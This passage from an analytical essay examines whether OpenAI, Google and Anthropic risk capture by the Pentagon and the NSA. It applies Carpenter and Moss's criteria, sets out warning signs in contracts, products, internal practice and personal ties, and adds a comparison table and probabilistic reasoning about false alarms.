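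The NSA also has its own interests here. Reuters reported that the agency was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let it see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of many encryption programs and failed. If the NSA learns of a weakness first, it can warn the public or exploit the weakness. It did warn the public in this case, which counts against the idea that it simply wanted to keep the discoveries.

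Anthropic's part in the pause is especially informative because the NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which had excluded the company from its systems. The NSA had nonetheless reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. If Reuters' sources are right, a company can cooperate with a government on a serious danger while fighting it in court over a contract. Anthropic may also have cooperated partly because it had already learned what could happen if it refused.

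The companies' discoveries seem to have changed the government's conduct too. In June, Trump signed an order giving agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the move. VandeHei writes that the companies' findings prompted the NSA to warn the public sooner than even the companies had expected.

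This is better evidence of influence than anything known to have come from the 2025 contracts, because the government acted on specific information from the companies. Another developer could have had the same effect by reporting the same weaknesses, though a careless one might have published them first or failed to protect them from theft. But the NSA already wanted stronger encryption on American networks, so the companies were helping it do its job, whereas Anthropic had been asking the Pentagon to give up uses of AI that the Pentagon wanted to keep.

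## Signs that accommodation is becoming capture

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their cryptography findings, as a government agency wanted, but this isn't capture because they apparently thought it wise anyway. Many other changes AI companies have made for the Pentagon are harder to classify.

### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists tend to see capture wherever an industry benefits from a rule. They cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to fight the new federal railway commission, because it would come to take the "business and railroad view of things". Writers have often used the letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but it shows only that one lawyer expected them to. Likewise, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal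 refusal rates" in a document, but the request doesn't show whether OpenAI complied.

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- Set out what the public interest required, in terms that other people could show to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
- Show that the industry meant this to happen, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

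They admit that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common.

The public interest is again the hardest part, because it depends on what Engstrom (2013) calls a difficult counterfactual. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested getting around this by treating the laws Congress has passed as the public interest and asking whether policy has drifted away from them. If the baseline were instead an AI company's published commitments, an accuser would have to show that something the customer did caused the company to move away from those commitments and towards what the customer wanted.

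The requirement of intent doesn't carry over as well. Carpenter and Moss apply it even to cultural capture, but an engineer posted with a military unit can lose her independent judgement without anyone planning it. For a supplier, it should be enough to show that the customer's conduct plausibly caused the change. This looser standard will produce more false alarms.

Carpenter and Moss count threats among the mechanisms of capture, but Hempling (2014), in *Regulatory Capture*, treats threats to a regulator's job as corruption and says that capture is "neither corruption nor control". Hempling's distinction is useful for AI companies because a captured company would see no reason to restore a limit it had dropped. A company that gives in to a threat but still thinks the use is unsafe knows it has broken its commitment, and may restore the limit once the threat has passed.

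Even evidence on all three points can mislead, because establishing capture also requires showing that the company has stopped deciding for itself which limits matter. The public case against Anthropic is more complete than any against OpenAI or Google. After the Pentagon told it to remove all its written restrictions, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the last two.

### Research on capture in AI policy

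Most research on capture in AI concerns companies' influence on governments. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) listed 15 ways industry can influence policy and asked 17 experts from universities, government and civil society which ones AI companies use. Fifteen interviewees described agenda-setting, in which companies steer what officials discuss and which standards they use. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information.

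Several of these also work in reverse. The Pentagon sets the agenda when it defines a safe model as one that never fails a commander, and it controls nearly all the information about how soldiers use the models. Wei and colleagues also list private threats, by which they mean companies threatening officials, but leave them out of their discussion as less relevant to the United States. Threats matter much more when the government applies the pressure, as Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic showed. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) observes that proposals for governing AI rarely consider that the government itself might be the threat.

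*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a June 2026 paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. National interest was one of the most common arguments for weaker regulation. Google's executives made a similar argument about global competition when they dropped the company's pledge on weapons.

Neither study measures how much capture there is. Wei and colleagues collected expert opinions, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to quantify capture. A list of warning signs has the same limitation, because it can help people decide where to look but can't prove what happened.

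### Signs in the contract

**The limits only repeat the customer's own rules.** A lawyer can test this by striking out a clause and asking whether the customer could then do anything new. If not, the supplier has added no limit of its own. The innocent explanation is that the supplier studied the customer's rules and found them strict enough. Anyone with the full contract can make this check, so Congress has good reason to keep asking for the text.

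**The customer alone interprets the limits.** Undefined words such as "appropriate" are a warning. Stronger evidence would be a case where the supplier said a use broke the limits, the customer disagreed, and the supplier carried on without anyone else reviewing the dispute. Commanders need to be able to decide during an operation, but someone with a security clearance could review the decision afterwards. The Pentagon's inspector general or the staff of a congressional committee could find out whether such disagreements occur and who wins them.

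**The company hides the terms from its board or safety staff.** This sign is present when the people responsible for a commitment have never read the clauses that affect it. The law may be what prevents them, since reading a classified annex requires a clearance. But a company can seek clearances for one director and one senior member of its safety team. It could also give an outside auditor a list of who read the contract and when, without revealing anything about military operations.

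### Signs in the product

**Safety settings change at the customer's request.** Many of these changes are harmless fixes to filters designed for the public. Vincent reported that by September the Pentagon had begun using "military-tuned" versions of frontier models. A change becomes a sign of capture if it loosens a control that protects a red line and the company's safety staff either objected or never got to test it. The engineers who make the change would know whether it meets both conditions.

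Outside testers, such as those at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could check whether accommodation has become capture by giving the commercial and military versions of a model the same two sets of requests, one of ordinary military tasks and one of uses the company forbids. If the military version refuses fewer of the ordinary tasks but just as many of the forbidden ones, the company has accommodated its customer without giving up its limit. Like classifiers, the test would work better for biological weapons than for surveillance.

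**The supplier cannot observe use.** A supplier shows this sign if it can't find out, even months later, whether its model played a part in a particular operation. This lack of visibility lets the supplier go on assuming that its customer respects the limits. It is not itself a loss of judgement, since armed forces have good reason to keep operational secrets from contractors, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though it couldn't see how officers used Claude.

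The customer may not be able to do the checking well itself. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its testing of major weapons and its assessment of the risk to civilians. It also questions whether the Pentagon has enough data to monitor suppliers' proprietary systems. Shanahan, the first chief of the Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he used to discuss testing publicly, leaving out anything sensitive, because "I owe it to people to talk about this".

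**No request has ever been refused.** The customer may know the limits and avoid asking for anything that crosses them, so a record without refusals is weak evidence of capture unless there have been many requests. An independent supplier that refused 5 percent of the requests reaching its reviewers would have about a 60 percent chance of refusing none of the first ten, but less than a 5 percent chance of refusing none of the first 60. A company's board could count requests and refusals and publish the totals without describing individual requests.

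### Signs inside the company

**The revisions all loosen the rules and cluster around contract awards.** Outsiders can check this by listing every published change with its date, whether it loosened or tightened the rules, and the customers it affects. The innocent explanation is that the company wrote its early rules too broadly and learned from experience.

Revisions can easily appear to cluster around deals by chance. The six months on either side of Anthropic's partnership with Palantir and of the award that the CDAO announced in July 2025 together cover the whole period from May 2024 to January 2026, so any revision in that period would count as close to a deal. The rules that the revisions removed are more informative than the timing.

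**The company punishes dissent.** It is a serious sign if staff lose their jobs, promotions or access to a project after raising concerns through the channels the company told them to use. Managers may say the person was performing badly, and sometimes they will be right. An outside lawyer could compare these employees with colleagues who complained just as forcefully about something unrelated to the customer. Dismissals after a sit-in are weak evidence, because most employers would object to people occupying an office.

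### Personal ties

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers in a new Reserve unit, Detachment 201. They included the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. Three more joined in June 2026, and the Army wants the unit to better connect the military and the commercial sector (Sampson, 2026, *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit*). The newcomers came from the internet company Cloudflare, the investment firm Sutter Hill and the former leadership of Reddit (Stan, 2026, *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow*).

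Dan Driscoll, then secretary of the Army, commissioned the second group. He left the Pentagon in September, and OpenAI announced on 2 November that it had hired him as a senior counsellor on national security (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, had joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Gwanhoo Lee of American University told Rogelberg that OpenAI was hiring prominent officials to strengthen its relationship and its business with the government.

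There is some evidence that the prospect of a job affects people's decisions. In a study of the revolving door between regulators and industry, cited by Wei and colleagues, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. An AI executive who hopes for a senior government post, or for promotion as a reserve officer, could be similarly tempted to go easy on the military. But that is an extrapolation, because the study looked at officials judging companies, not executives dealing with the government.

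A supplier also needs people who understand its customer. In a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel notes that lending staff between industry and government can build expertise but also raise the same revolving-door concern. Driscoll reportedly left after clashing with Hegseth, so he is unlikely to promote Hegseth's wishes. Anthropic set up an advisory council of former senators and national security officials in 2025 and later refused Hegseth's terms.

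A person's tie is a warning sign if that person helps decide which limits apply to the military. The company's board could check by asking who took part in each decision and who recused themselves. Government ethics offices could do the same for officials who expect to join a supplier. Wei and colleagues recommend training those offices in AI.

### The signs applied to three companies

| Sign | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
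|---|---|---|---|
| Limits only repeat the customer's rules | Partly: the weapons clause does, but the March surveillance wording may go further | Leaked terms contain no binding limit of Google's own | No: its two red lines went further |
| Customer alone interprets them | Partly: OpenAI says it controls its safety stack | Apparently, on the leaked terms | Unknown |
| Safety settings change at its request | Pentagon asked for fewer refusals; actual settings unknown | Agreed to help adjust filters, according to the leak; actual changes unknown | Claude Gov had weaker safeguards; unknown who asked for them |
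| Supplier cannot observe use | OpenAI says it can; the oversight terms are secret | Protesting staff say it can't; terms unknown | Yes, by its own account in court |
| Revisions all loosen and cluster around awards | No: loosened in 2024, tightened in March 2026 | Dropped its weapons pledge five months before its award | Loosened most military limits but kept two |
| Terms hidden from board or safety staff | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
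| Dissent punished | No known case over the Pentagon deal | About 50 dismissals over an Israeli contract; Google says for disruption | No known case |
| No request ever refused | No: it says it rejected the "minimal refusal" wording | Left a drone contest; otherwise unknown | No: it refused to drop two limits |
| Personal ties | Nakasone, Driscoll and Weil | Staff on a Pentagon advisory board in 2019; current ties unknown | Advisory council of former officials |

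Google shows more of the contractual signs than the others, but this finding depends heavily on leaked terms that may be incomplete. Several of OpenAI's cells rely on the company's own statements. Anthropic's record is fuller because the company went to court, where it chose much of what it presented but the government could challenge it. Adding up each company's cells would be a mistake, because a company that kept everything secret would get the best score.

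Google comes closest to meeting an adapted version of Carpenter and Moss's standard, but the evidence is incomplete. Its current terms are far from the clear baseline set by its 2018 pledge. However, Google dropped that pledge in February 2025, and there is no evidence that the Pentagon asked it to. By the time the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" in 2026, Google no longer had a weapons pledge to break. Capture is therefore harder to prove when a company withdraws its promises early.

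### Which signs are strong alone

A sign is strong if it would be common in a captured company and rare in an independent one. Three of the signs can be strong on their own, if the evidence is specific enough:

- The company loosened a control protecting a red line over its safety staff's objections.
- It punished someone for raising a concern through the proper channel.
- It repeatedly accepted the customer's reading of a limit after concluding that the reading was wrong.

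The last of these signs could also point to coercion, so an investigator would need to ask whether the company had been threatened and whether its managers still disagreed in private.

The other signs matter mainly in combination. A clause that repeats the customer's own rules is fairly harmless if an independent party interprets them, but if the customer also decides what they mean, the supplier has set no limit on the customer. A supplier that has never refused a request is more worrying if it can see what people ask for and there have been hundreds of requests. Personal ties matter more if the person who has them also approved a change to the safety settings.

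Weak signs add up only if they have separate causes. As an invented example, suppose an observer puts the chance that a company has been captured at 20 percent, then finds three signs, each twice as likely in a captured company as in an independent one. If the signs are unrelated, together they raise the odds of capture from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of about 67 percent. If all three appear because the contract is classified, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability rises only to about 33 percent. A single sign ten times as likely in a captured company would raise the probability from 20 percent to about 71 percent.

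Secrecy is the most common reason that several signs appear together. It can stop a supplier from seeing how its AI is used, keep contract terms from its safety staff and hide any refusals from the public. Someone who counts these as three separate signs will conclude that almost every supplier of classified AI has been captured.

### False alarms

An independent company will usually show some of the signs. If each of the nine signs had a 20 percent chance of appearing for innocent reasons, and they were unrelated, about 87 percent of independent companies would show at least one, and the average company would show nearly two. One or two weak signs therefore justify questioning the company but not accusing it.

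False accusations also do harm. A company that gets the same criticism for fixing an overcautious filter as for abandoning a red line has less reason to keep the red line. It may also learn to hide harmless changes. Critics can make fewer false accusations by checking whether the company made the same change for other customers, such as hospitals and banks. If it did, the Pentagon probably wasn't the cause.

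A company can also change its mind for good reasons, such as when its safety team tests a model, finds it more reliable than before, and relaxes a limit that the company had always based on unreliability. But the test results should predate the decision and be good enough to persuade someone who doesn't work on the military account.

### Mistaking refusal for independence

A company can refuse a customer without being independent. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls Anthropic's rejection of the Pentagon's demand the most consequential decision the company has made, but says it isn't clear whether the motive was real commitment, commercial positioning or an attempt to reach a compromise. Anthropic had reason to think many of its staff and commercial customers would approve. A company that keeps a limit because its other customers support the limit hasn't been captured by the military, but it may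 drop the limit if those customers lose interest.

A company's refusal is evidence only about the use it refused. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) says that Anthropic's resistance was the most forceful any major AI company has shown to any government. It also points out that Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave, does not govern military deployments. By the time Anthropic refused, it had allowed offensive cyber operations that it once banned. It may have judged those changes carefully, but its refusal over autonomous weapons and surveillance doesn't show that it did.

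Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, raised a related objection with The Intercept, noting that Anthropic and OpenAI had proclaimed firm red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. The contracts do list autonomous systems as an area of work, alongside intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. But the phrase can also cover a self-driving supply truck or a program that repairs software, so it doesn't prove that either company had crossed its red line.

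Some refusals are more informative than others. Google gave up little by leaving the drone contest. Anthropic explained its two limits to the Pentagon in private before the dispute became public, and it kept them after a threat that could have cost it billions. This is good evidence that it judged those two uses independently, even if it also hoped to gain customers.

It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's other government work, such as the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos. The public doesn't know what limits apply there, who interprets them or whether Anthropic has refused the agency anything.
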